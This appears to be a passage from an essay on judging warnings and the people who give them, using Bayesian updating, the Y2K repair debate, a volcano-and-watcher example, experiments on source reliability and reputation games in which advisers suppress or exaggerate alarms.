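People can therefore reasonably become less convinced that an event will happen while growing more nervous about the coming year. Falk and colleagues tell of a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. As the hour passed, the geneticist increasingly doubted that the dean would call, but also grew more reluctant to anesthetize another bottle of flies, which would wake and escape if the call came. In the example of the 20-year warning, an audience that trusts the warner's figures and has a cost-loss ratio of 3% for each year's protection should do nothing at first and start protecting itself after seven quiet years.

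Most people find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems about a letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and about a late bus. None of the students who had to give numbers got a full set right, and only 12 of the 61 saw that the overall chance falls while the chance at the next step rises. In about two-thirds of the answers, students treated one of these chances as constant. Some left the overall chance at 80% however many drawers turned out to be empty. Others subtracted ten percentage points for each empty drawer, which is too much. An audience that made this second mistake with the 20-year warning would estimate 37.5% after five years instead of 43%, and would give up on the warning too soon.

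Warners also have to update their forecasts. One who said "50% within 20 years" should be saying "43% within 15" after five years without the event. Repeating "50% within 20 years" at that point issues a new warning that covers five more years. This can be legitimate, because if the danger has a constant risk of 3.4% a year, the chance over the next 20 years is always 50%, however long the quiet has lasted. But the quiet should gradually reduce the audience's trust in the 3.4% figure. The odds that this warner is right, rather than a skeptic who says the event will never happen, fall by 16% after five quiet years and by half after 20. It takes 66 quiet years to reduce them tenfold.

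Warners who are certain of the event do not update at all. Falk and colleagues cite the story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. With *L*₀ = 1, he is still certain after five empty busts and expects to find the pearl in the sixth. Holmes was right, but an audience that initially gave his theory a 50% probability should have lowered that probability to 1 in 7 after the fifth empty bust.

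If a warner gives neither dates nor probabilities, the audience doesn't know which average wait to test. An average wait of 20 years would make ten years without the event about 61% likely, while an average wait of 1,000 years would make them 99% likely. The warner can always say afterwards that they meant the longer wait, so a decade without the event barely damages their credibility.

An undated warning should earn little credit in advance. If an audience already believes that an event happens once every 1,000 years on average, which implies a risk of about 0.1% a year, it learns nothing from a warning that the event will happen someday. If the event then happens, a warner who had given it a 2.5% chance in that year deserves about 25 times as much credit as one who had given it 0.1%. Careless and careful people can also issue undated warnings with equally little risk of being proved wrong,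 so the audience learns little about how careful the warner is. Listeners can still judge the warner's argument on its merits, but they shouldn't give the warning extra weight just because nobody has ever proved the warner wrong.

### Warnings that people act on

Suppose the boy says that a wolf will get in unless the village mends its fence. If the villagers mend it and no wolf gets in, his warning is void because its condition wasn't met. The quiet night is only weak evidence about whether the danger was real. If a mended fence keeps wolves out 95% of the time, the chance of a quiet night was 95% with a real danger and 100% without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the villagers should become very slightly more skeptical that the danger was real, and they can't treat the quiet as proof that the fence worked.

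The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, raised this problem on a large scale. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read "00" as 1900. In the 1990s experts warned that banks, power supplies and air traffic control might fail on January 1, 2000 unless organizations repaired their systems. The repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States, according to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. On the day, there were hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

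The best evidence that Y2K repairs prevented harm comes from tests in which engineers set the clocks forward. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several. When a Swedish nuclear utility ran such a test in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. Visa found that 10% of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. BP told its consultants that a fault it found in its offshore platforms justified its whole repair program.

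Some faults also got through. A computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work and so had a reason to defend it, but engineers or hospitals observed these specific faults.

The main evidence on the other side is that places and businesses that prepared little had few problems. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) points to Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999, to Eastern Europe, which largely ignored the problem, and to millions of small businesses. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger in print before 2000, concludes that most of the money was wasted. In this view, organizations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the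 rest only if they failed.

Quiggin also argues that 1999 was an early test. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, as systems began to handle dates in 2000, but there were no reports of critical failures. Many of those systems had already been repaired, which weakens this evidence. Still, over 70% of American companies reported Y2K faults before the new year, and the public noticed almost none of them. The companies evidently fixed most faults quickly, which supports Quiggin's case for waiting.

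Defenders of the repairs say that the countries which appeared to do nothing still had some protection. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that suppliers distributed software patches worldwide, which protected customers who had made no preparations. Late starters also paid much less. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, the cost of repairing a line of code fell from between $1 and $2 in 1996 to a few cents. Italy did spend money on preparations. Thomas quotes figures from the Center that put its 1999 spending at $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The Center's figure for Bulgaria, though, was only $2.

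Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done so too. That is a good argument against Australia's spending, but it does not show that the bug was harmless, since somebody had to write the patches.

Settling the matter would require systems that nobody had repaired, even through a supplier's update, but that otherwise resembled the repaired ones. Countries are poor comparisons because they differed in how much they depended on computers and how openly they reported faults. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Center's official website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. A better test would have been to pick some payroll and school systems at random before the date, leave them alone, and record how many failed and how long each took to fix. Nobody would do this with a nuclear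 reactor, but engineers could run an unrepaired copy of its software with the clock set forward. Neither method would show whether thousands of simultaneous failures would have caused others. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin complains that almost no serious peer-reviewed research compared the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

Some of the Y2K warnings can be scored separately even without such research. The programmers who said that unrepaired software would mishandle the date were right. Those who expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside other equipment) to fail were badly wrong, because tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. In November 1999 a British business group called Taskforce 2000 advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The group gave dates and had already taken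 account of how little those countries seemed to have done, so later repairs do little to excuse this false alarm. The warning that critical services would collapse without any repairs remains untested.

Conditional warnings also protect the people who give them. Quiggin notes that managers who recommended full repairs could credit their work if nothing failed, while those who recommended waiting would have taken the blame for a failure. Thomas admits that some people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and partly to get others to act.

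### Recording a warning so that it can be scored

Warners can avoid most of these disputes by writing down a few things in advance:

- Describe the event so precisely that a stranger could tell whether it had happened, and name the person or body that will decide. "The river rises above four meters at the town bridge" is better than "serious flooding".
- Give probabilities for several dates, such as 10% within five years and 30% within 20. The audience can then begin scoring after five years.
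- If the warning depends on what people do, give one probability for the case where they act and another for the case where they don't. Say what counts as acting, and pick out similar cases where people are unlikely to act, so that the audience can watch those too.
- Make forecasts at regular intervals, including when the danger seems small. Otherwise the record will consist of whatever people remember after a disaster or a false alarm.
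- Enter every change of mind as a new forecast with its own date, and leave the old one in place.
- Mark warnings that rest on the same evidence, so that nobody counts one mistake ten times.
- Choose the scoring rule in advance, along with a simple forecast to compare against, such as the base rate.

For example, an engineer might write that a dam has a 20% chance of overflowing by the end of 2035 if the council doesn't raise it and a 2% chance if the council does, and specify that the river authority's gauge readings will be used to determine whether it overflowed. If the council raises the dam and it doesn't overflow, the engineer gets a logarithmic penalty of 0.02 for the 2% forecast. The 20% forecast gets no score, but the audience can still learn something about its accuracy from similar dams that nobody raised.

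## Why an unreliable warner does not show that the danger is small

A council can use a well-kept record of its engineer's forecasts to judge how reliable the engineer is. It must still assess the dam separately, because the dam may be weak even if the engineer who says so is a poor forecaster. Aesop's villagers treated the boy's honesty and the danger from wolves as one question, although his lies were not evidence of how many wolves lived in the hills.

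An audience can treat the warner's reliability and the size of the danger as separate questions by using joint inference. The audience assigns a probability to every combination of the two and updates all these probabilities together.

### The volcano and the watcher

Suppose a town lies below a volcano that is either live, with a 5% chance of erupting each year, or extinct. A watcher on the slope is either informed or indiscriminate. An informed watcher warns in 90% of years if the volcano is live and in 10% if it is extinct, while an indiscriminate watcher warns every year. The town initially gives each of the four combinations of volcano and watcher a 25% probability, so learning only which kind of watcher it has would not change its view of the volcano.

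The watcher then warns five years in a row, and the volcano stays quiet. For each combination, the town multiplies the chance of five warnings by the chance of five quiet years. It then divides each product by the sum of all four, 2.231, to get the new probabilities:

| | Informed watcher | Indiscriminate watcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live volcano** | 0.9⁵ × 0.95⁵ = 0.457, giving 20.5% | 1 × 0.95⁵ = 0.774, giving 34.7% | 55.2% |
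| **Extinct volcano** | 0.1⁵ × 1 = 0.00001, giving almost 0% | 1 × 1 = 1, giving 44.8% | 44.8% |
| **Total** | 20.5% | 79.5% | 100% |

After five warnings, the town's trust in the watcher has dropped from 50% to about 20%, but its belief that the volcano is live has risen from 50% to about 55%. The belief rose because an informed watcher on an extinct volcano would almost never warn five times in a row, so the warnings almost rule out that combination. Trust fell because an indiscriminate watcher was certain to give five warnings, while an informed one had at most a 59% chance of doing so.

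Most of the damage to the watcher's reputation comes from this unbroken run of warnings. The warnings alone would have cut trust in the watcher to 23% and raised belief in a live volcano to 61%. The five quiet years then lowered trust by only two more percentage points and belief in a live volcano by six.

### When belief in the danger should fall

Write *r* for the town's initial trust in the watcher. After *n* warnings and *n* quiet years, the town should multiply its odds that the volcano is live by

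[*r* × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − *r*)] / [*r* × 0.1ⁿ + (1 − *r*)] × 0.95ⁿ.

The fraction is the effect of the warnings, and 0.95ⁿ is the effect of the quiet years. In the example they are 1.59 and 0.774, which together multiply the odds by 1.23. The fraction approaches 1 as *r* approaches zero. It can't go below 1 as long as informed watchers warn more often about live volcanoes and indiscriminate watchers behave the same way whether or not a volcano is live.

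When a warner is completely discredited, the audience should therefore go back to believing what its other evidence supports. That evidence includes quiet years, which count against the danger only to the extent that a real danger would have made them less likely. Suppose the watcher confesses after five years that he never looked at the volcano. The town's belief in the danger should drop from 55% to 44%, the level it would have reached after five quiet years without a watcher.

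Belief in the danger does fall if the quiet years outweigh the warnings:

| Change to the example | Belief in a live volcano afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Eight years instead of five | 49% |
| Twenty years | 29% |
| Initial trust in the watcher of 20% | 47% |
| A live volcano erupts in 10% of years | 48% |
| A live volcano erupts in 20% of years | 34% |

If we change one number at a time, belief that the volcano is live ends up below 50% when the number of years is eight or more, when initial trust in the watcher is below about a third, or when a live volcano has more than about a 9% chance of erupting each year. Two towns that initially agree about the volcano can also respond to the same evidence in opposite ways. The town that starts with 50% trust in the watcher becomes more worried, and the one that starts with 20% becomes less worried. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role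 of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show more generally that differences in initial trust can make people's beliefs diverge even if their views about the hypothesis don't affect how they weigh the evidence.

This argument assumes that whether the watcher is informed is independent of whether the volcano is live. Suppose instead that scientists study live volcanoes and leave extinct ones to cranks, so that the watcher has an 80% chance of being informed if the volcano is live but only 20% if it is extinct. The town still starts with even odds that the volcano is live and even odds that the watcher is informed. After five warnings and five quiet years, its belief in a live volcano should fall to 39%, because evidence that the watcher is a crank is now also evidence that the volcano is extinct. This inference is legitimate, but the town needs some evidence that cranks tend to watch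 extinct volcanoes.

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann consider it plausible that an instrument's reliability is independent of the hypothesis if our reasons for trusting the instrument have nothing to do with whether the hypothesis is true. They also examine cases where the instrument and the hypothesis rest on related theories. If the watcher reads his instruments by the same theory that led people to think the volcano was active, refuting that theory should reduce both our trust in his readings and our fear of an eruption.

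### Doubting a source because of what it says

The town could see whether the volcano had erupted, but an audience that can't check the outcome may judge the source by how plausible its message sounds, like the reader who suspected the email asking for money. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare two models of how to judge a source this way.

In the first, which Bovens and Hartmann developed further in a 2003 book, a source is either perfectly reliable or a "randomizer" that says yes with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth. A watcher who warns every year is a randomizer with *a* = 1. If the audience gives the danger a probability *h* and the source's reliability a probability *r*, then after one warning

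new belief in the danger = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*],

new trust in the source = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*].

A warning lowers trust in its source whenever *h* is less than *a*, but it raises belief in the danger as long as there was any trust to begin with. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch cite a case in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (2018) with *h* = 30% and *a* = 90%, in which trust falls from 50% to 25%. By the first formula, belief in the danger rises from 30% to 47.5%. If two more independent witnesses then give the same warning, belief reaches 80% and trust in the first witness recovers to 42%.

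A source that says yes and later no to the same question can't be perfectly reliable, so in this model trust in it drops to zero. As Merdes and colleagues note, belief in the hypothesis then returns to its starting level.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can lower belief. For example, a scout reports whether he has found tracks, and then whether lambs are missing. Each sign is present 30% of the time if there are wolves and 10% if there are none. The villagers think the scout is equally likely to be reliable or to say yes 90% of the time regardless of what he finds. Starting from even odds, his first yes raises their belief in wolves to 54.5%, but his second lowers it to 52.3%, because he now seems more likely to be saying yes regardless. Their belief stays above 50% however often he says yes.

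The first model assumes that unreliable sources are pure randomizers. Real ones rarely are, and *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau) treats this assumption as a limitation of the model. The second model, used in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson 2011) and related work, allows every degree of reliability from 100% down to zero. A source at 50% is useless, and one at zero is "anti-reliable", or always wrong. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson 2014) derives two rules from this model. A message raises belief in what it asserts if average trust in the source is above 50%, and lowers it if average trust is below 50%. Trust rises after a message the audience already thought more likely true than false, and falls after one it thought unlikely.

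A warning from an anti-reliable source, one that warns more often when things are safe than when they are dangerous, would be evidence that the danger is small. Most bad warners aren't like this. Olsson gives the example of a friend who always forecasts rain, and who is therefore completely reliable on wet days. The standard version of the model can't represent this friend properly, because it assumes that a source is equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no.

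The model can also mislead an audience that applies it to one report at a time. Merdes and colleagues point out that users normally do this, treating their latest belief and latest trust as independent starting points for the next report. This ignores the connection between the two: if the danger is real, the earlier warnings were right and the source deserves more trust. The table shows the effect for a danger that the audience initially thinks is 5% likely, using one of Merdes and colleagues' starting distributions for trust, which averages two-thirds. The source repeats the same warning, checking again each time, and there is no outcome yet.

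| Warnings heard | Belief in the danger, full joint calculation | Belief in the danger, one report at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 4.9% |

After four warnings, the shortcut leaves the audience slightly less worried than if it had heard nothing. In the full calculation, average trust also falls, to 40%, but belief in the danger quadruples. The full calculation requires people to remember every report and start again from their original beliefs each time, which Merdes and colleagues think is unrealistic. If people do use something like the shortcut, repeated warnings could reduce their belief in a danger.

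Judging a source by how plausible its reports are may not make beliefs much more accurate. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents who received ten reports from one source and started with no view on whether the hypothesis was true. Agents who revised their trust in the source using either model ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of agents who kept their trust fixed at two-thirds.

### How people revise both beliefs

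People adjust their trust in a source to what it says, at least in simple written scenarios. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked some participants to rate how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then rate it again after learning who had made it. Other participants rated the source's reliability before and after hearing the claim. One unexpected claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, while the expected version recommended plenty to drink. The source was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

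The researchers ran both tasks first with volunteers recruited mainly through Lund University in Sweden (99 people rated claims and 131 rated sources), and then with 79 people per task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The average changes were:

| | Lund sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after hearing that a reliable source made it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, after hearing that an unreliable source made it | −0.72 | −1.73 |
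| Source, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last figure in the online sample is inconclusive because its plausible range, −0.64 to +0.22, includes zero. The evidence that a surprising claim hurts its source is therefore weaker than the evidence that an unsurprising claim helps its source.

A third experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read that the nurse had told someone about a cough remedy, then rated a neutral claim by the same nurse about a new heart medicine. The neutral claim scored 0.64 points higher on average after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Compared with no first claim, an expected claim made almost no difference (+0.09) and an unexpected one lowered the rating by 0.56, though this drop narrowly missed the researchers' standard for a clear effect.

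Collins and colleagues interpret the drop in belief after an unreliable source endorses a claim as a sign that people treat such sources as anti-reliable, taking their endorsement as evidence against the claim. If so, people make the mistake that the volcano example warns against, since an addict's approval is no reason to think worse of drinking fluids. But the drop may have a more reasonable explanation. Participants first saw each claim without a source, and may have given it some credit because researchers had presented it. Learning that it came from an addict would then have removed that credit.

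When an expert warns of something unlikely, people can lose trust in the expert and still become more worried. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, asked 100 people about a British stock market crash within six months. Participants initially thought a crash 32% likely and rated economists' reliability at 60%. After one economist declared a crash completely certain, their belief in a crash rose and their trust in that economist fell, as the Bovens-Hartmann model predicts. Trust recovered as two more economists agreed. When participants then learned that all three had studied at the same school, which had a poor reputation, they lowered both their trust and their belief in the crash. A second experiment with another 100 people repeated the first pattern. In that experiment, belief and trust also fell when participants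 knew only that the economists had shared a school, not whether it was a good one.

### Past prophets of doom

If past false predictions of doom show only that people who raise alarms are unreliable, we should give a new alarm little weight and go back to our other evidence about the danger, as in the volcano example. In that case, the false predictions don't show that the danger is small, though people often argue that they do.

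In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed the online argument that AI will be safe because coffee once caused alarm and turned out to be safe. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and compared it to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

Alexander then considers a better version of the argument, in which the coffee story might be a reminder of many groundless panics. But people also worried too little about many dangers, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline, and Alexander thinks nobody has shown which mistake is more common. He finds the same weakness in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but that story alone does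 little to show that superintelligent AI is possible.

Alexander also observes that an example's value as evidence depends on how it was chosen. Suppose we think it equally likely that 10% or 50% of serious worries come true, so our estimate for the next one is 30%. If we pick a past worry at random and it was groundless, our estimate should drop to about 24%. If an opponent searches a hundred old worries for a groundless one, they will almost certainly find one at either rate, so our estimate should stay at 30%. Alexander doubts that even a fair sample would matter much, because we have so much more direct evidence about whether things are dangerous. That seems too dismissive where direct evidence is scarce.

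The argument is much better when the old warnings and the new one rely on the same reasoning. Suppose ten forecasters each divided the known reserves of a different metal by its yearly use and predicted when it would run out. All ten were wrong, because miners found more. Now someone makes the same calculation for an eleventh metal. An audience that began with a uniform prior about how often such forecasts come true should give this one a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. The failures are evidence against the shortage itself as well as against the forecaster, because whatever made the earlier calculations wrong will probably make this one wrong too. The forecasts are not independent, for much the same reason that the economists who had shared a school were not.

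How much a record of failed forecasts should lower the estimate of a new danger depends on several details. The audience has to count successes too, and a single shortage that did arrive would raise the estimate from 8% to 15%. If the old forecasts had each claimed only a 5% chance, their failure would prove little. The estimate also depends on who decides which forecasts to group together. "Forecasts from known reserves" share a specific flaw, while "things people worried about" puts coffee in the same group as tobacco. And if a danger would kill everyone, nobody could read a record that included a success, so an unbroken run of failures is weaker evidence than it would be for metal shortages.

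Direct evidence can still outweigh the class's record. If a geological survey produces results that are 20 times as likely if the eleventh metal is running out as if it is not, the estimate should rise from 8% to about 65%. Even a low estimate may justify precautions. Suppose ten similar volcanoes have all turned out to be extinct, and the town estimates an 8% chance that its own is live. The risk of an eruption next year is then about 0.4%, which still justifies protection if the loss from an eruption would be more than 240 times the cost of protection.

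## How suspicion of bias makes honest warners hold back

The watcher on the volcano followed a fixed rule and never considered how his warnings would look to the town. People who issue warnings usually do consider this, and some change what they say as a result. Economists study this with games in which the warner has a hidden type, such as biased or unbiased, that the audience tries to infer. They look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior.

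The engineer who warns the council that its dam may overflow might be giving her best judgment, or she might have a private arrangement with the firm that would raise the dam. Her warning is cheap talk, meaning she gives up nothing by sending it and the council can't verify it at the time. The council can only wait for the outcome and then decide how far to trust her next warning.

### Telling the truth in order to lie later

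Even a badly biased source may have reason to be accurate for a while. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modeled people who become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information, and worked out when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, give an example from the Second World War. When the Germans took over a Soviet spy network called the Red Orchestra, they kept it transmitting and at first sent Moscow accurate and important information. Presumably they wanted Moscow to believe a false report at a decisive moment.

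Ettinger and Jehiel tested a version of Sobel's game in the laboratory. A sender and a receiver play 20 rounds. In each round the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The sender knows the truth and sends a message. The receiver then picks a number between 0 and 1, trying to get as close to the truth as possible. One sender in five is benevolent and always tells the truth. The rest are malevolent and want the receiver to be as wrong as possible. The receiver learns the truth after every round, and the fifth round counts five times as much as any other.

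A single lie reveals that a sender is malevolent, which gives malevolent senders a reason to wait until the fifth round to lie. But if they all waited, receivers would learn nothing about the sender from four true messages and would be wary in the fifth round. In equilibrium, malevolent senders therefore lie 48% of the time in the first round. Those who have not yet lied do so 46%, 39% and 20% of the time in the next three rounds, and always in the fifth. About 14% of malevolent senders reach the fifth round without having lied, so a receiver who has heard four true messages should raise the probability that the sender is benevolent from 20% to about 65%.

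In the experiment, about 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the equilibrium share. They also earned more than the others, because receivers trusted them too much. Ettinger and Jehiel think most receivers assumed that malevolent senders lie at random half the time. After four true messages, a receiver who assumes this is 80% sure that the sender is benevolent and sees only a 10% chance of a lie in the most important round, compared with 35% in equilibrium. A record of telling the truth on small matters is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems if the source may be waiting to lie about a large one.

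Senders in this game know the truth exactly, so a single lie destroys their credibility. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to sources whose own information is sometimes wrong. These sources can manipulate an audience repeatedly, and the audience never becomes certain that they are dishonest, because any lie might have been an honest mistake. Suppose every source's information is right 90% of the time and dishonest sources lie one time in eight. An honest source's reports are then false 10% of the time and a dishonest source's 20%, so a false report only halves the odds that the source is honest.

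### Why an unbiased adviser might suppress an alarm

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) asked whether a good source would tell the truth, as these models assume. He imagined a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she says so, policymakers may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment, only so that they will listen to her later.

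The same game can describe an engineer who is deciding whether to raise an alarm. It has two rounds, and each proceeds as follows:

1. The dam is either in danger or safe, with equal probability.
2. The engineer gets a signal of which it is. The signal is right with probability γ, which is more than one half but less than one.
3. She raises the alarm or says that the dam is safe.
4. The council chooses a level of protection between 0 and 1.
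5. Everyone sees whether the danger was real, and the council revises its opinion of her.

Her reputation, λ, is the council's probability that she is unbiased. The council's loss is the squared gap between its level of protection and the truth, as in the Brier score, so it does best by setting protection equal to the probability of danger. An unbiased engineer wants what the council wants, while a biased one wants as much protection as possible, whatever her signal. Both care about reputation only because it affects the council's second decision.

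It is easiest to begin with the last round, when reputation no longer matters. An unbiased engineer then reports her signal truthfully and a biased one always raises the alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after an alarm is

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time. If the council is certain that the engineer is unbiased, her alarm raises the probability of danger from 50% to 90%. The probability rises only to 77% if her reputation is 80%, and to 63% if her reputation is 50%. But when she says the dam is safe, the council believes her completely and puts the probability of danger at 10%, because a biased engineer would never say so in the last round.

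An unbiased engineer therefore enters the second round wanting a good reputation, since without one her alarm will have less effect. Suppose for now that she also tells the truth in the first round. A biased engineer will then raise the alarm whenever her signal indicates danger, and with some probability ν even when it doesn't. If an alarm proves correct, the engineer's reputation becomes

λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν]).

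This is lower than λ whenever ν is above zero. When the dam is in danger, an unbiased engineer raises the alarm only if her signal is right, but a biased one may raise it even if her signal is wrong. Biased engineers are therefore slightly more likely than unbiased ones to raise a correct alarm.

The next table applies Morris's formulas to an engineer who starts with a reputation of 80% and whose signal is right 90% of the time. In the first column, a biased engineer cares equally about both decisions, so she always raises the alarm. In the second, she cares ten times as much about the later decision and raises an unfounded alarm only about 13% of the time.

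| First-round outcome | Later decision matters equally | Later decision matters ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 78% | just under 80% |
| False alarm | 29% | 65% |
| Correct silence | 100% | 82% |
| Miss | 100% | 82% |

An engineer who misses a real danger gains as much reputation with the council as one who correctly says that the dam is safe, and both end up with better reputations than an engineer whose alarm was right. This is reasonable because the council is looking only for bias, and a missed danger is good evidence that the engineer wasn't trying to sell it a taller dam.

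### How silence turns into babbling

An unbiased engineer who sees signs of danger has to choose between a better decision now and more influence later. In the model, if a biased engineer would always raise the alarm, an unbiased one with an 80% reputation tells the truth until the second decision matters about 42 times as much to her as the first. With a 50% reputation, the figure is about 14. An engineer early in her career could reach even these high ratios, because she may well expect dozens of later decisions.

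She suppresses the alarm much sooner when danger is rare. In Morris's game, danger and safety are equally likely. If the base rate of danger is 1% instead and the signal is no more accurate, even an unbiased engineer's alarms will be false 92% of the time. Her reputation after raising one will average 33%, compared with 73% in the original game. If she could be mistaken for the same biased engineer as before, she now suppresses the alarm once the second decision matters about eight times as much as the first.

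Once the council expects her to suppress some alarms, she is more tempted to suppress others, because the council learns less from each alarm and she loses less by withholding it. In Morris's original game, if an engineer with an 80% reputation reports every sign of danger, the council's estimate is 67 percentage points higher after an alarm than after silence. If she reports only half the signs she sees, the gap shrinks to 33 points, because a larger share of alarms comes from biased engineers and silence is less reassuring. If she reports one sign in ten, the gap is 9 points.

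A biased engineer eventually stops raising alarms too, since they damage her reputation and hardly anyone believes them. If the second decision matters enough to the unbiased engineer, her desire to distinguish herself from a biased one leaves only a babbling equilibrium in the first round, in which the messages carry no information. The council rationally ignores them and cannot use them to tell the two types of engineer apart.

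Morris points out that babbling is certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, so concern for reputation silences people when their silence does the least harm. An engineer who expects a dam to fail tomorrow and drown a town has little reason to protect her influence over next year's drainage plans. Grace complains that people save their one chance to raise an alarm for an undeniable danger, and Morris's argument suggests that they are sometimes right to do so. But the argument assumes that the engineer can tell which alarm is important. If a large danger first appears as a series of small signs, she may keep quiet about each one because the decision at hand looks minor.

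A longer relationship doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An unbiased engineer who always told the truth would eventually become trusted, but she may earn trust sooner by suppressing one alarm. Morris gives an example with an endless series of decisions in which even an extremely patient unbiased adviser with a poor reputation has reason to lie.

### What the audience gains by keeping score

Fear of losing her reputation can silence an unbiased engineer, which raises the question of whether the council should track her reputation at all. Morris compares this game with one in which a different council makes the second decision and knows nothing about the first. The comparison shows three effects of reputation.

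The discipline effect is that a biased adviser behaves better. When the later decision matters ten times as much, the biased engineer raises unfounded alarms 13% of the time instead of always, and the council's average squared error in the first round falls from 0.143 to 0.098. The error would be 0.090 if the council knew the engineer was unbiased.

In the first round, the council learns whom to trust (the sorting effect). When both decisions matter equally, this knowledge reduces its average error in the second round from 0.143 to 0.135, or about 6%.

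The political correctness effect is that an unbiased adviser may lie. If this leads to babbling, where messages carry no information, the council's error in the first round rises from 0.143 to 0.25, the same as with no engineer. The discipline and sorting effects also disappear, because the council learns nothing from messages that don't depend on who sends them. The council would do better if it could commit to forgetting what the engineer said.

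Which effect is stronger depends on the stakes and on the engineer's starting reputation. As long as unbiased advisers still tell the truth, tracking advisers' records can only help the council. Morris shows that an equilibrium in which unbiased advisers tell the truth exists whenever the current decision matters more to the council and the unbiased adviser than the later one does.

### When the audience suspects a different bias

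These results depend on the direction of the suspected bias. Suppose the council thinks the engineer may be working for the dam's owner, who doesn't want to pay for repairs. Morris's game is symmetrical, so we can swap the two messages and keep the numbers. In the last round, if her reputation is 80%, her assurance that the dam is safe leaves the council thinking the danger is 23% likely, compared with 10% if it fully trusted her. In the first round, if a biased engineer would always say the dam is safe, saying so lowers her reputation to 78% even if the dam holds, while an alarm raises it to 100% even if it's false. An unbiased engineer who cares enough about later decisions may therefore warn of dangers she doesn't believe in.

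A false alarm can therefore hurt one warner's reputation and help another's, depending on which bias the audience suspects. Audiences suspected consultants who sold Y2K repairs of a bias toward alarm, and critics suspect the same of AI companies when they accuse the companies of warning for publicity. A manufacturer's own safety inspector is instead suspected of playing down danger. With a public official, part of the audience may suspect alarmism while another part suspects a cover-up.

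If a single audience thinks the engineer is equally likely to be biased in either direction, there is an equilibrium in which she tells the truth, because neither message makes her look worse. This works only when there are two possible messages. If she can choose from a scale of warnings, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle, where nobody looks like an extremist. An alarmed engineer and an unalarmed one might then both report a "moderate" risk.

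The political correctness effect arises only if the bad source always pushes the audience in the same direction. In Sobel's game and in Bénabou and Laroque's, the bad source instead wants the audience to be wrong whatever the truth is, so it would stay silent about real dangers as readily as it would invent false ones. Alarms are then no more suspicious than silence, and a good source loses nothing by telling the truth.

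The effect also depends on information that the audience can't check. If the engineer's signal were always right, the council could treat any mistake as proof of bias, which would keep both types truthful if they cared enough about the second decision. The same is true if she can show afterwards what her signal was. An engineer who dislikes lying is also harder to silence, because she still has some reason to tell the truth when nobody believes her alarms. Morris's model fits expert judgment better than instrument readings, and public debate better than employment, since an employer could pay for accuracy.

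### Deliberate false alarms and doubts about skill

*Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) shows that saying something unpopular does not always prove an adviser's honesty, even though it may seem that only a sincere person would accept the damage to her reputation. The paper adds to Morris's game a third round and an adviser who always tells the truth regardless of the consequences. All advisers in the model know the true state exactly.

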